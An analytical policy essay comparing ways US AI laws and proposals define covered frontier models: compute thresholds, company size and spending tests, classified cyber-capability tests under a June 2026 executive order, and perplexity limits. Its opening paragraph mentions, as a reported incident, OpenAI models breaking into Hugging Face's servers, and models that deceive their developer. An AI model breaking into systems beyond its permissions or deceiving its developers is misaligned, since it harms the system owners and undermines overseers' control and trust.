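A lower compute threshold doesn't help if the duties attached to it are too narrow. Anthropic's framework and SB 53 require a developer that loses control of a model to report it only if someone is killed or injured. The FRONTIER Act would require a report even if nobody is hurt. If OpenAI lost control of its models, in the relevant sense, when they broke into Hugging Face's servers, the Act would have required a report, provided that the models had been trained with more than 10^26 operations. Anthropic's framework would have covered smaller models, but because nobody was hurt, OpenAI would have had a clear duty to report only if the models had also deceived it in a way that increased catastrophic risk. A law meant to catch such incidents would work best if it combined the FRONTIER Act's definition of an incident with Anthropic's compute threshold.

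In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would reach models trained with a tenth as much compute as those covered by the FRONTIER Act, but would make them harder to stop. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court first (Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, without going to court. Safety advocates criticized the Anthropic bill for making models harder to stop and for letting outside evaluators certify themselves. Anthropic agreed to rewrite a different part, on which state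 laws the bill would override.

### Sacks's objection

Sacks attacked the bill's compute threshold the day after the leak. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On November 30, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he put leading models at about 10^27 operations, 100 times the proposed threshold, and argued that rich laboratories could absorb compliance costs more easily than smaller rivals.

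Sacks is right that the proposed threshold of 10^25 is far below the largest training runs, and the comparison with 10^27 is roughly right for those runs. Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training compute is 50 times the threshold. But the largest models are not always the most capable, as Anthropic's disclosure showed, and 10^25 is much closer to the compute that a very capable model now needs.

His point about start-ups depends on the second condition. If the bill limits coverage as the June framework does, a start-up would have no duties until it had $500 million in AI revenue or spent $1 billion a year on research. Cesar Fernandez, who handles state and local government relations for Anthropic, told WIRED that it was hard to imagine a start-up meeting that threshold. Dario Amodei, the company's head, had already answered the broader charge that it wants rules to protect its own position,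 writing in August that Anthropic tries "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies" (Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026)).

However, Sacks said "eventually", and the law could cover more companies over time. A run of 10^25 operations might cost only $8 million by the end of 2028. By then the compute condition would exclude few companies that wanted to train their own models, so the law's limit would depend almost entirely on the size test. The revenue figure in that test rises only with inflation, while AI revenue is growing much faster. A software company with $100 million in AI revenue would pass $500 million in four years if that revenue grew by 50% a year.

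The framework also doesn't define "AI-derived" revenue. If a company adds an AI assistant to an office program it already sells, officials would have to decide whether to count the whole subscription, only the price increase or nothing. Counting the whole subscription could bring in many established software companies, even if the $500 million figure stayed the same.

A government agency could also change the criteria. The framework recommends that an agency review them at least once a year, and says rulemaking could have a broader role if there were safeguards against giving the agency too much discretion. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, it doesn't limit changes to one direction. It also raises the possibility of a capability threshold, which could cover small developers if it replaced the size test.

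Sacks's concern is therefore reasonable for successful mid-sized companies but weak for start-ups. His argument about fixed costs also applies mainly to mid-sized companies. If evaluations, reports and security cost every covered developer $10 million a year, that would be 2% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue but 0.05% for one with $20 billion. Congress could reduce that difference by giving mid-sized companies lighter duties, as the FRONTIER Act does with its tiers, without exempting the capable models that large companies train below 10^26.

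### Regulating companies instead of models

If the size test mostly determines which developers a law covers, the law could drop the compute threshold. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for regulating the largest developers as companies in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. Such a rule might cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development, whatever the size of its models.

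This would avoid many of the counting problems of compute thresholds. It wouldn't matter whether generating synthetic data counted toward the total, or whether a small model learned from a larger one. A company couldn't escape the rules by splitting its work into several runs of 9 × 10^25 operations. The rules could also cover things that don't belong to any one model, such as how a company protects its research or uses AI agents internally.

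The main objection is that a company's spending is an indirect measure of what its models can do. If algorithms keep improving, a capability that takes a $190 million training run today may cost less than $10 million in three years. A company that spends $50 million a year on AI could then develop that capability while staying far below a $1 billion threshold. The largest spenders would probably have developed it first, giving regulators some warning, but the smaller company would have no duty to test its model.

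A spending test can also catch companies that pose little of this kind of risk, such as a carmaker that spends $1 billion a year on self-driving software but never trains a general-purpose model. This is one reason to keep a compute threshold alongside the spending test. A rough threshold would be enough, because it would only have to exclude such companies, not identify the most dangerous models.

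The definition of spending would become more important. The FRONTIER Act counts amounts "attributable" to AI development, but a company may use the same data center to train new models and to serve customers. The bill also counts spending on security and evaluation, so a company just below the threshold could cross it by hiring more safety testers. That effect is probably small, but Congress could remove it by excluding such spending.

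California will face similar choices as it puts SB 53 into practice. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie report by Ziosi and others, lists which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how the state manages AI risks for years. Ziosi and others expect California's experience to inform federal policy too. The FRONTIER Act, however, would override much of SB 53.

### The June order and tests of capability

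President Trump signed an executive order on June 2, 2026, that creates a voluntary system for showing "covered frontier models" to the government before release. The order doesn't define the term or set a compute threshold, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). Instead, it gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop classified tests of how well models can carry out advanced cyber operations and to decide what result makes a model covered.

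A developer whose model qualifies can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which may happen well before the public release. An earlier draft reportedly asked for up to 90 days. The White House withdrew that draft on May 21 after Trump reportedly worried that it would hold American companies back against Chinese competitors (Arnold & Porter).

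This approach directly measures a capability the government cares about. A small model that is very good at finding software flaws could qualify even if its training used less than 10^25 operations, while a much larger model without that skill would not. Latham & Watkins nevertheless expects the federal definition to cover few models beyond those above the existing compute thresholds, because the administration wants light regulation. Even if the firm is right about the number, the two methods could still select different models.

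The main objection to capability tests is that they come too late to tell a developer how well to guard the training run. The order partly addresses this by letting developers ask officials whether a model still under development qualifies. But because the tests are classified, a company may not know what result to expect, and outsiders can't check whether officials treat competing companies alike. The tests also measure only cyber capabilities, so a model could be dangerous in biology without being covered.

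Public tests would be easier to check but harder to keep useful, since developers could train their models to do well or badly on them. Few proposals have done the work needed to write such tests into law. OpenAI published a framework for federal regulation in June, eight days before Anthropic's. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that OpenAI specified the parts on overriding state law far more fully than the measurement methods and threshold definitions on which the rest depends. Without those methods and definitions, a capability threshold mostly leaves the cutoff to be decided later.

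### Perplexity

On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, made a more specific proposal. They suggested that AI developers agree on limits to how far models may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web reported that they had perplexity in mind as the measure, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

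Perplexity is a model's loss on a different scale. When a model reads a text, it assigns a probability to each possible next token. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and:

perplexity = e^loss

If a model always gives the correct token a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4, as though it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity.

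One advantage of perplexity over other tests of a finished model is that a developer can estimate it before training, because loss is the one result that scaling laws predict reliably. Perplexity also accounts for better pre-training algorithms. If a new method lets a developer reach the same loss with a third of the compute, a compute threshold would treat models trained with the old and new methods differently, but a perplexity limit would not.

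Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that a threshold based on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. The losses for OpenAI models published with his reply illustrate the first point. If they are in natural-logarithm units, GPT-4o has a perplexity of about 2.47, o3 about 2.46 and GPT-4.5 about 2.40. A rule covering models with a perplexity below 2.45 would catch GPT-4.5 but not o3, even though o3 scores 12 points higher on the capability index because of reinforcement learning.

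A company at the limit could therefore stop improving its pre-training and put the compute into reinforcement learning. Compute thresholds that count every stage of training don't have this weakness. Perplexity also depends on the text used to measure it, so a regulator would need a shared text that no developer had trained on. Perplexity might still help track progress in pre-training, but as the only test for a covered model it would have missed the main advance of the past two years.

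### How the options compare

The table compares the options on four practical tests. The second row adds Anthropic's size test to the lower compute threshold.

| Option | Known before training? | Can outsiders check it? | Spares small firms? | Follows capability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | Yes | Partly, from chip use | For now, because of the cost | Poorly, as many capable models are below it |
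| 10^25 operations and a large developer | Yes | Partly, from chip use and company accounts | Yes | Better today, but less so as algorithms improve |
| Company spending alone | Yes | With access to accounts | Yes | Only indirectly |
| Capability tests | No | Only with access to the model and the tests | Not by themselves | Best, for the abilities tested |
| Perplexity | Roughly | With access to the model and a shared text | For now, because of the cost | Misses reinforcement learning |

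Only tests based on compute or company size can establish before training whether the rules apply, while capability tests track risk most closely. This again favors using compute and size as a first filter, as Anthropic's framework and the FRONTIER Act both roughly do. They set different thresholds, and the lower one seems better for large developers. Covering too many of their models mostly means some extra testing, which these companies can pay for, whereas the higher threshold leaves out models known to be at the frontier.

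The size test also makes it safer to let an agency raise or lower the compute threshold. Under SB 53, lowering the threshold to 10^25 would extend at least the lighter duties to every smaller developer above it. If a size test applied to the whole law, the same change would affect only companies that can pay for compliance. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors could let the compute threshold fall and still protect small firms by forbidding the Under Secretary to lower the revenue and spending thresholds.

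No size test can catch a small company that trains a dangerous model cheaply. A capability test without a size condition could, but many developers would have to pay for tests to show that their models are harmless, unless the government tested the models itself. The June order comes closest to such a test, since it sets no minimum size for the developer or the model. But it is voluntary, so a small developer with a dangerous model could decline to take part.
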